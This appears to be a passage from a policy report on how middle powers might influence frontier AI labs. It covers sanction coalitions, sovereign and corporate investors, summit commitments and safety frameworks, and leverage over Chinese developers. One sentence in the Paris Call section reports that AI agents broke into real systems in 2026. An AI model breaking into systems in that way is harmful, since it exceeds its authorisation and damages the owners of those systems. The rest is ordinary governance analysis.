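Members would start by ending exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restricting imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons as precedents for treating outsiders differently.

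The agreement would also define red lines in AI research and set a penalty for crossing each one. As a country's research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. They would all act at the same time, so that the superpower could not single out one member for blame and any retaliation would fall on the whole group. The paper found no such smaller steps in nuclear threats.

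As a last step, members would use force, claiming a right of self-defence on the grounds that the most dangerous research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This is the weakest part of the plan. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments disagree about how far that covers attacks that have not yet happened. Attacking a training run would be much harder to justify on these grounds, and a treaty cannot bind countries that have not signed it. Leicht describes the plan as threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. An attack on an American data centre could lead to war with a nuclear power, so Washington would have good reason to doubt that members would carry one out.

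### Which countries could activate it

The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a country could sign without taking on its burdens or antagonising anyone. The threshold is meant to be high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without a superpower joining.

The IMF estimated in October 2025 that the world economy was worth about $117 trillion that year, so members would need a combined GDP of about $23.4 trillion. They would also need about 1.65 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people.

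| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Both thresholds met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK | 21% | 6% | No |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 7% | 3% | No |

Rich countries can reach the GDP threshold easily, but the population threshold is harder. The six rich members in the second row could reach it without India, but they would need at least four more very populous countries. Adding Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria would still leave them about 100 million people short. The EU and India together would reach both thresholds.

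India is unlikely to join, because the agreement would require it to restrict imports of American AI services. It wants more access to those services and relies on American money for its data centres. The EU would also be difficult to bring in. Export controls are mostly a national power there, as Casteels points out, but the bloc sets trade policy, so a few willing members could not easily adopt the import restrictions alone.

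The thresholds also measure the wrong thing if the main aim is to cut off chips. The four countries in the last row hold almost all the important chokepoints outside the United States, yet they are nowhere near either threshold. The EU and India would reach both, but their membership wouldn't bring in Japanese materials, Korean memory or TSMC. Size still makes the later trade penalties stronger and the agreement more legitimate, so the agreement could keep the thresholds and also require the main chip suppliers to join.

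### Defection, retaliation and a way out

Leicht calls the plan "admirably honest" about what it would take to influence frontier development, but thinks it gives members great rewards for defecting and no off-ramps, and that it would be impossible to persuade such different governments to accept it. The United States could offer deals to members or threaten them one by one, much as in the earlier example of five countries and a $15 billion offer.

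The authors reply that the agreement could impose heavy penalties on members that leave, but they accept that penalties would not be enough and that members' leaders would also have to believe deeply in the danger. A trade deal would not tempt leaders who expected even a well-controlled American superintelligence to end their country's independence. In the inequality, this belief greatly increases B, the loss from backing down. The reply is sound but incomplete, because the agreement would have to last through several elections in every member country, and a new government might not share its predecessor's fears.

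Members would face American retaliation on top of the harm they did to themselves. A country that stopped importing American AI services would lose models that its companies and hospitals already use. A new ban on chip supplies would also hurt American developers much more than Chinese ones, because China already cannot buy EUV machines and American rules have kept the best foreign memory from it since late 2024. Washington could plausibly argue that its allies were helping China catch up.

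Members would also want to know how the agreement could end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight earlier treaties, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends limiting AI for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide what conditions must be met before development can safely continue. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

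Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have all signed, so the countries building frontier AI are limiting themselves. In a coalition of middle powers, the same right to withdraw would weaken the threat. A ban on Korean memory would take about five months to have a noticeable effect on a laboratory, and by then a member that gave notice on the first day could already have left. Washington would therefore have good reason to wait and see which members left. A longer notice period would strengthen the threat but make governments more reluctant to sign.

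No government has adopted the plan, which the paper says depends on acting early. Diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough at first, but would work much less well once a superpower believed that superintelligence was two to five years away. The paper argues that even then, severe restrictions could slow the superpower's programme and give the coalition time to prepare a military deterrent. Acting early also matters because the superpowers are adding chips to their data centres every month and the United States is building more chip factories at home. But governments would then have to accept these losses before most of them believed in the danger.

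A smaller demand would require much less from a coalition. Suppose a developer expected a ban on Korean memory to cost it $10 billion. Spending $90 million a year on outside testing would be worthwhile to avoid even a 1% chance of that loss. But South Korea would still struggle to convince anyone that it would severely damage its biggest export industry over a safety test.

South Korea could instead offer an incentive to developers that accept outside tests. High-bandwidth memory is scarce, and developers and chip designers compete for it, so Seoul could encourage SK Hynix and Samsung to give priority in new supply contracts to chips for those developers. The two companies would have to cooperate, and they might reasonably ask to be paid. Washington might still object, but US developers would miss out on priority supply if it stopped them from accepting the offer.

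## Foreign investors in the frontier labs

Frontier developers need money as well as chips, and some of it comes from middle powers. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, owns about 13% of OpenAI. Anthropic has sold shares to state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and to a Canadian pension fund. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, it has also sold shares to the South Korean memory-makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Most of these investors have little say in how the companies are run, and only SoftBank has provided enough money to be hard to replace.

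### What an investor can control

Voting shares let investors help choose a company's directors. A board seat gives an investor a vote on major decisions and an early view of the company's plans. Spark Capital, an American firm, is the only venture investor known to have a seat on Anthropic's board, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026).

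Some investors also have consent rights, which let them veto particular changes. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. Microsoft used the negotiations to secure rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a promise from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Other investors pay in stages and attach conditions to the later payments. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, and Augment reports that part of that money depends on milestones.

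Even without any of these rights, an investor can refuse to fund the next round. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the company's plan to seek money from the Gulf in a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025. He worried that the prospect of more money would give investors there "soft power" over the company. He proposed to take whatever they would invest without further concessions, and to refuse if they asked for any.

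The strength of this threat depends on how easily the developer can find the money elsewhere. Suppose an investor offers $5 billion for a stake, but only if the developer accepts outside testing that costs $90 million. If other investors would pay 1% less for the same stake, refusing costs the developer $50 million, so it refuses. If they would pay 10% less, refusing costs $500 million and the developer does better to accept the tests.

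### Which governments can direct the money

SoftBank is a private-sector company, and its founder, Masayoshi Son, is its largest shareholder. Japan's government can't tell it what terms to seek from OpenAI. The government does regulate the banks that lend to SoftBank, including Mizuho, which helped finance SoftBank's first OpenAI payment of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). But putting pressure on a bank would be a very indirect way to get OpenAI to run a safety test.

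The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, is even harder for a national government to direct. The province of Ontario and the teachers' federation choose its board, which must by law invest for the benefit of the plan's members. Canada's federal government has no role in its investment decisions.

Singapore's government owns GIC, which manages much of the country's reserves, and ministers sit on its board. The government says it does not interfere in individual investments. It could change that policy, though companies might then be warier of taking GIC's money.

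The Gulf funds are closest to their governments. Qatar's emir appoints the board of the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs Abu Dhabi's MGX. Either government could easily use an investment to press a diplomatic demand. Developers and American officials know this, so they have good reason to limit the rights that come with the shares.

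State-backed investment can also give Washington influence over the investor. In 2025 Japan promised to put $550 billion into American projects as part of a deal for lower tariffs. Under the agreement, the US president chooses the projects and can raise the tariffs again if Japan declines to fund one.

### How replaceable each investor is

SoftBank provided $30 billion of the $41 billion OpenAI raised in its 2025 funding round, according to TechInformed. It invested another $30 billion in three equal payments in April, July and October 2026. That brought its total to $64.6 billion, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion in its 2026 round, according to Your AI Reference (2026), so SoftBank's share fell from nearly three-quarters of the 2025 round to about a quarter of the 2026 round.

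OpenAI would still have struggled to replace $30 billion at short notice, but SoftBank would also have hurt itself by withholding the money. At the 2026 round's valuation of $852 billion, a 13% stake in OpenAI is worth about $111 billion. If a public refusal to invest had cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, SoftBank would have lost about $11 billion, more than any of its three payments. SoftBank's finances already depend heavily on confidence in AI. Kageyama's *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (2026) reports that it lost $7 billion in the quarter to September. Ten days after those results, its shares fell by as much as 16.6% in a day, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026).

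GIC is much easier to replace. The Business Times reports that it put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds and owns about 1% of the company. It co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026, as did MGX. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. GIC had supplied about 3% of the money raised.

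Anthropic's stock-market listing in November made any single investor matter even less. The company sold about $79 billion of new shares to the public and arranged to sell another $26 billion privately, based on figures in EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The total is about 23 times what GIC had invested. The public offering was six to seven times oversubscribed, according to Lim's *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors* (2026), so other buyers would have taken the shares of any fund that withdrew.

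Middle powers have invested in xAI too. QIA and MGX joined its $20 billion round in January 2026, and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion. SpaceX took over xAI the next month, so these investors now own small stakes in a much larger company that Elon Musk controls. When SpaceX listed in June, it raised $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), 25 times Humain's investment.

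### SoftBank's deadline for OpenAI

SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI is the clearest case of a foreign investor making its money conditional on a change at a frontier developer. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which controlled a commercial arm that capped investors' profits. OpenAI wanted to turn that arm into a more conventional company with ordinary shares and no profit cap.

On 31 March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, and planned for other investors to provide $10 billion of it. The first $10 billion arrived in April. The other $30 billion was due in December, but SoftBank Group (2025) said in its annual report that it would cut this to $10 billion "if certain conditions" were not met. The main condition was that OpenAI finish restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore stood to lose up to $20 billion, though Fortune reported that it could look for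 other investors to make up the difference.

By late October, SoftBank's board had approved the final $22.5 billion of its investment on the condition that the restructuring went ahead, according to a report in The Information that Reuters (2025) could not immediately verify. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, two months before the deadline. SoftBank paid in full on 26 December, which raised its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

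OpenAI already wanted to restructure when SoftBank set its condition. It had published a plan in December 2024, and investors in its previous round could ask for their money back if it did not convert within two years. So the cost of complying, C in the earlier inequality, was small or negative. SoftBank's deadline probably affected the timing, because with up to $20 billion at risk, OpenAI had a strong reason to settle with the other parties before the new year.

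OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee its nonprofit, and they won concessions on governance and safety. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The final agreement also kept a safety committee under the nonprofit, with the power to halt a model's release. SoftBank's deadline may have helped the attorneys general, because OpenAI did not have time for a long dispute. But they were American officials, and SoftBank's condition concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, not the safety of its models.

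None of this was influence by Japan, because its government did not set the condition and the restructuring would have gone ahead in the same way without any action by Japanese officials. The investment may have affected frontier AI more than the condition did, since $30 billion buys a great deal of compute. If OpenAI could not have raised as much elsewhere, SoftBank sped up development.

### Anthropic's founders and trust

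Anthropic's shares give outside investors almost no control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public's Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes, however many of them exist. Even if a coalition of governments bought every Class A share, Anthropic's founders could still outvote it. According to the filing, Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

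There are two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share of the votes splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, their share disappears. Class A holders would then have more influence, but the trust would still choose most directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust doesn't manage the company from day to day. An investor that won over the trustees would therefore still need the directors and managers to act.

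Anthropic's biggest American investors, Amazon and Google, also have little voting power. Before the listing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that both would hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. But they could still put pressure on the company as suppliers or distributors. They supply its computing, and sales through cloud companies' marketplaces bring in about 44% of its revenue.

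Among the middle-power investors, Samsung and SK Hynix come closest to this position because they make the memory in AI chips. Owning shares in Anthropic gives them a reason to help it get chips, and means they would lose slightly more by withholding supplies.

OpenAI is also hard for shareholders to control. Its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the commercial company and can replace them, so SoftBank can't elect a director with its 13% stake. But OpenAI will need large private investments until it goes public, and that need gives SoftBank more leverage over OpenAI than GIC has over Anthropic.

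### American review of foreign stakes

The US government can also stop foreign investors from gaining control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could threaten national security. The president can block a deal or order an investor to sell.

Since a 2018 law, the committee can also review small stakes in companies with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to private technical information, or a part in decisions about the technology. An investor can avoid this kind of review by giving up those rights, but those rights would help it influence safety. Certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK are exempt from the rules on small stakes, so they can ask for such rights more freely.

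In 2024 the American chip company Cerebras delayed its stock market listing while the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States examined a planned investment by G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The two companies changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and in March 2025 Cerebras announced that the committee had cleared the investment.

Developers can also turn investors away. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold most of its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to CNBC. A company owned by Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala became the largest buyer, but the shares carried no voting rights.

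### Asking for safeguards or national access

The Norwegian state has gone further than most in using its investments to ask for safer AI. Its oil fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, owns shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. In August 2023 the fund published its expectations of companies that develop or use AI, including board oversight and proper risk management. The fund can vote for shareholder proposals in line with them, but at Alphabet the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes.

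The fund could also threaten to sell its shares, but in November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules under which the fund drops companies. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, and the US State Department had objected that autumn to the fund's sale of its shares in the machinery-maker Caterpillar. In the inequality, the losses from selling and from American retaliation (E + R) were larger than the loss from backing down (B).

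Private investors can have safety aims. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has long funded research on the dangers of AI. He has said he invests in AI companies partly to displace money from people who care less about safety. Any influence he had on Anthropic would be his own rather than Estonia's.

Gulf states have been more interested in access. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi and plans to make ChatGPT available throughout the UAE. MGX had already invested in OpenAI, and the UAE also agreed to invest in American data centres. In November xAI and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia and plans to deploy Grok across the country. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI within months.

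In both cases, investment and access were parts of the same relationship, so the money may have helped these countries get the data centres. But xAI and OpenAI also gained customers, energy and building sites, so they would have had reason to make the deals even with a country that owned none of their shares. The projects also needed American permission to import advanced chips.

GIC describes its role as supporting Anthropic's growth. According to Chong (2026), in *'IPO and beyond'*, it uses its worldwide network to help the company expand. When Washington cut off foreign users in June 2026, Singaporeans lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, weeks after GIC helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion funding round. Even a contract guaranteeing Singapore access to Anthropic's models would not have overridden such an order.

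## Summits, voluntary commitments and what the labs did next

A government can host a summit without a large market, chip suppliers or shares in a developer. It needs only enough standing for others to accept the invitation. Since 2023, Japan, the UK, South Korea, France and India have held meetings on AI, and most have obtained promises from frontier developers. The easiest to check is the promise companies made in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies for managing severe risks.

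### What a host can do without force

A summit's host chooses the subject, and ministers and companies then have to prepare a position on it. Britain made severe risks the subject of the first AI summit, in 2023. France moved the discussion towards investment and sovereignty fifteen months later.

A host can also set a deadline. A company that half intends to publish a safety policy can put it off indefinitely, but at a summit journalists will ask where it is. In the earlier inequality (p × L > C), the only loss the host can threaten is embarrassment, so the method works when complying is cheap. Suppose a safety policy costs a developer $3 million in staff time, and being the only company without one would certainly do $5 million of damage to its reputation. The developer would publish the policy, but if the host asked it to hold back a model worth $1 billion, it would refuse or sign something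 vague enough to leave the decision to the developer.

A list of signatories also shows who refused to sign. A middle power can bring American and Chinese officials together more easily than either superpower can, because each would suspect the other's motives for hosting.

### The record since 2023

| Event | Host | Governments that signed | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process, October 2023 | Japan | The G7 | Some later agreed to report on how they follow a voluntary code |
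| Bletchley, November 2023 | UK | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To work with governments on testing models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and UK | 27 countries and the EU | To publish safety frameworks and set limits on risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | About 60, but not the US or UK | No new joint commitment on severe risks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | More than 80, including the US and China | To share data on AI use and test in more languages |
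| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | Nine by 10 November, but not the US or China | To disclose risks and be able to shut models down |

Japan used its G7 presidency to produce a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers. In 2025 the OECD added a standard questionnaire about the code. About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published their answers that April, but nobody verifies them. Much of the code, such as adversarial testing and protecting model weights, repeats what seven American companies had promised the White House in July 2023, so Japan's main addition was the regular reporting.

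At Bletchley, eleven countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The companies were slow to do so. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four developers involved had not yet given the institute pre-release access to their models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute wrote the following month that it had seen "real engagement" and had tested one model before deployment. Access later became common, so Bletchley probably helped start the testing that led to the fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States announced its own testing institute during the summit, but President Biden had signed a long executive order on AI two days earlier, so Britain may have affected only the timing.

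Governments then missed a target they had set at Seoul. According to the UK government, they had aimed to develop proposals on severe risks to discuss before the next summit in France, but the Paris declaration set no limits on risk. Chatham House quotes Emmanuel Macron's remark around that time that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage", which was about French independence rather than safety. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration but signed the one in New Delhi, which placed few demands on frontier developers.

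### What sixteen companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. In a framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what level of ability will trigger a response, and what the response will be.

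The signatories also had to define the point at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable". They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below that point, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). On paper, this promise affects the pace of development as well as safeguards, so it goes further than anything AISI or the EU has obtained. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

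Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is an American nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

| Result by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published after it | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
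| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

An earlier version of METR's list, from March 2025, has the same twelve companies, though xAI's policy was still a draft. None of the companies that missed the deadline published a policy for at least nine months afterward. They got some bad press when they missed it, but no more as the delay continued.

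Nine of the eleven American companies kept the promise to publish a framework, compared with three of the six from middle powers and none of the three from China. The summit hosts had little success even with companies under their own jurisdiction. South Korea's Samsung published a policy only for AI that runs on its devices, and Mistral missed a deadline that fell at a summit in its home country's capital. Cohere and Naver did publish frameworks, although their models, like Mistral's, were behind the frontier and so arguably less dangerous.

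### What the frameworks contain

The frameworks share a basic structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes protocols for evaluating severe risks and reducing them through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. The common structure makes it easier for outsiders to compare companies and for lawmakers to require frameworks from all of them.

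The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracked the sixteen original signatories, found just after the deadline that ten had not fully kept the promise. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, so an unreasonable standard isn't the only reason the scores are low. The study scored only what companies had written down, and they may do more or less in practice.

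Its most relevant finding for Seoul, on intolerable risks, is that every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, so a promise to stop at those thresholds means little. Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate".

Even when a safety framework is clear, it is hard for outsiders to check whether the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that companies' compliance with their own policies often remains unclear. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had promised to commission outside reviews.

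### Later revisions

Some companies have since weakened their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments less specific or less strict without a clear justification. They also found that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

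Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. TIME reported that it had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping would not help if other developers carried on. The dropped promise was close to the one Anthropic had made at Seoul, and the Seoul commitments gave Britain and South Korea no way to enforce them.

Google DeepMind and xAI did strengthen their frameworks in some revisions, but those came soon after the EU published its code of practice, so the code probably had more to do with them than the summits did.

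### How much of this Seoul caused

The companies that matter most had already published safety frameworks before the Seoul commitments called for them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates Anthropic's framework to September 2023, OpenAI's to December 2023 and Google DeepMind's to May 2024. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the commitments. Even the British announcement said that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so".

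Earlier diplomacy may have contributed a little to those three. Britain had announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before it. Anthropic published its framework about six weeks before the summit and OpenAI about six weeks after it. But METR had also been promoting such frameworks, and both companies employed people who wanted one anyway.

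The case that the Seoul commitments influenced companies rests on those that published frameworks later. Magic, a small American developer, published in July 2024, apparently before it had signed, so at most eight frameworks can be attributed to the commitments. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published within about a week of the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Every company on METR's list is also a signatory, but this is weaker evidence because companies that were willing to publish a framework were also more likely to sign.

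Most of these companies would have had to write a safety framework anyway, under the EU's code from August 2025 or California's law from January 2026. If Britain and South Korea had done nothing, Amazon and Microsoft would probably have published theirs about six months later than they did, and Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code, about eleven months later.

The idea behind those laws predates the Seoul summit, so the summit deserves less credit than if it had led to them. Stelling and colleagues note that California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives some legal force to what began as a voluntary promise. But California's legislature was considering a bill with a similar requirement in February 2024, three months before Seoul, and EU negotiators had agreed the main duties for the most capable models in December 2023. The summit may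 still have made the laws easier to pass by weakening the argument that frameworks were impractical.

The frameworks have sometimes burdened developers, but mainly those that had one before the Seoul summit. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and filters to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent two months later. The clearest burden on Amazon or Cohere was the time spent writing the framework.

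The Seoul summit therefore narrowly passes the tests of influence. It very likely made several companies act sooner than they otherwise would have, though this placed little burden on them. The frameworks have lasted, even where companies have weakened them. There is no good evidence that the summit stopped or delayed a model. Its most useful result may be the text of the commitments, which outsiders can cite against a company that signed, as British politicians did over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

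### The International AI Safety Report

Bletchley also led to a scientific report, modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provided the secretariat for the first edition. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN contributed to the interim version, published in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

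A report like this could give a middle power influence without bargaining. Most governments can't test frontier models themselves, and developers have an interest in how the public sees the evidence. A shared summary gives officials a source that no company wrote, and it could persuade a superpower that a danger is real. The climate panel's first report, in 1990, informed the negotiations for the climate convention that countries signed in 1992.

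It is much harder to find a decision about frontier AI that depended on Bengio's report. The best candidate is the EU's code of practice, which covers several of the same risks. Bengio led one of the groups that drafted the code, so the report's findings could easily have reached it through him. But the AI Act already named several of those risks, and other experts in the drafting groups knew the same research. A second candidate is the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The panel is a new institution rather than a change at a developer.

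Evidence also passes from developers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which lists Amazon's and Naver's frameworks among its sources. There is no well-known case of a developer delaying a release or adding a safeguard and giving the report as its reason, which would be good evidence of influence.

### The Paris Call

After AI agents broke into real systems in summer 2026, more governments wanted binding rules. On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the group, which included Finland and Norway, wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution.

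Seven weeks later Finland and Norway signed a much milder declaration, the Paris Call. It came out of a meeting Macron hosted on 9 November, which about 50 people joined by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as the first signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI.

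Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which requires almost nothing new of them. The firmest promise is to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use, which rules on sales don't cover. But developers can already switch off their own servers, and the declaration doesn't say when they must shut a model down.

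*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the text as too weak. The text sets no shared limits on risk and no deadline, and the deadline was the part of the Seoul commitments that worked best.

The companies that signed had already been asking for much of this. In June, OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, according to Gizmodo. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Sam Altman called for common standards and rapid reporting of incidents, and Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models, Xinhua reported. So even if both companies keep every promise they made in Paris, it will be hard to show that France changed their behavior.

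The missing signatures are more informative about France's influence. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Six weeks earlier, both companies had signed a White House plan for stronger internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that this plan had no enforcement mechanism either. Google and Meta were evidently willing to make voluntary safety promises to their own government. They may have objected to a particular part of the French text, such as the agreement to publish test findings in a standard format, but refusing Macron clearly had milder consequences for them than refusing Trump would have had.

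Leicht had expected this. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects, and that most people who decide about AI hadn't heard of an earlier appeal at the UN for "red lines". Supporters reply that such appeals give politicians a ready-made text to use once the public starts to care. The Paris Call partly supports this view, since it names the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork. So far, though, the later texts have repeated the earlier promises more than they have strengthened them.

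The governments that signed also agreed to offer confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. Governments can do this without any developer's consent. Britain, which has thousands of frontier AI staff under its jurisdiction, could gain more from these channels than from most of the companies' commitments.

Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China are both members, so the host could again convene both superpowers. But the G20 works by consensus, so either could block the text.

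## Leverage over Chinese developers

Most of the changes that middle powers have obtained came from American companies. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu are harder to influence because they earn less abroad, often publish their models' weights and take orders from a government that America's allies have little influence over. But several of them rent chips in Southeast Asia, which gave a few middle powers possible leverage over the pace of Chinese development. Washington took control of that leverage in November 2026.

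### Why the usual levers are weaker

Few Chinese developers have much foreign income to lose. MiniMax is one of the most international, with over 70% of its revenue coming from outside mainland China, but its total revenue was only about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025. At that rate, a country providing a tenth of its foreign revenue would bring in about $5 million a year. Even if outside testing cost only a tenth of AISI's budget, or $9 million, MiniMax would lose less by leaving the country than by complying. Its revenue may have grown a lot since then, but it started far below OpenAI's $20 billion.

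Alibaba is an exception. Its international shopping sites earned about $18 billion in the year to March 2025, so a government could threaten a business that Alibaba values much more than its foreign AI sales.

Open weights also make a ban less effective. The week Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model to their cloud customers. A government can regulate those companies, but it can't make anyone delete copies they have already downloaded. Users can also train the safeguards out of a copy, so any filter DeepSeek agreed to add would work reliably only on its own servers.

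Testing is easier in one respect, because AISI can download an open-weight model and examine it without permission. But unless the developer cooperates, AISI can test the model only after its release, when the developer has to leave any fix for the next version.

Supply threats are also weaker. The Netherlands can't threaten to cut off the supply of EUV machines because ASML has never delivered one to China. It could offer to allow sales in return for safer models, but Washington would almost certainly block the sales.

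### What DeepSeek changed after the bans of 2025

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025, and governments soon began to restrict it. Most were worried about users' data, which DeepSeek stores in China.

| Government | What it did in 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The privacy regulator asked DeepSeek for information, then ordered it on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data | The app left Italian app stores on 29 January, after the request but before the order |
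| Taiwan | Barred government agencies from using it, from 31 January | No known change by DeepSeek |
| Australia | Barred it from government devices on 4 February | No known change by DeepSeek |
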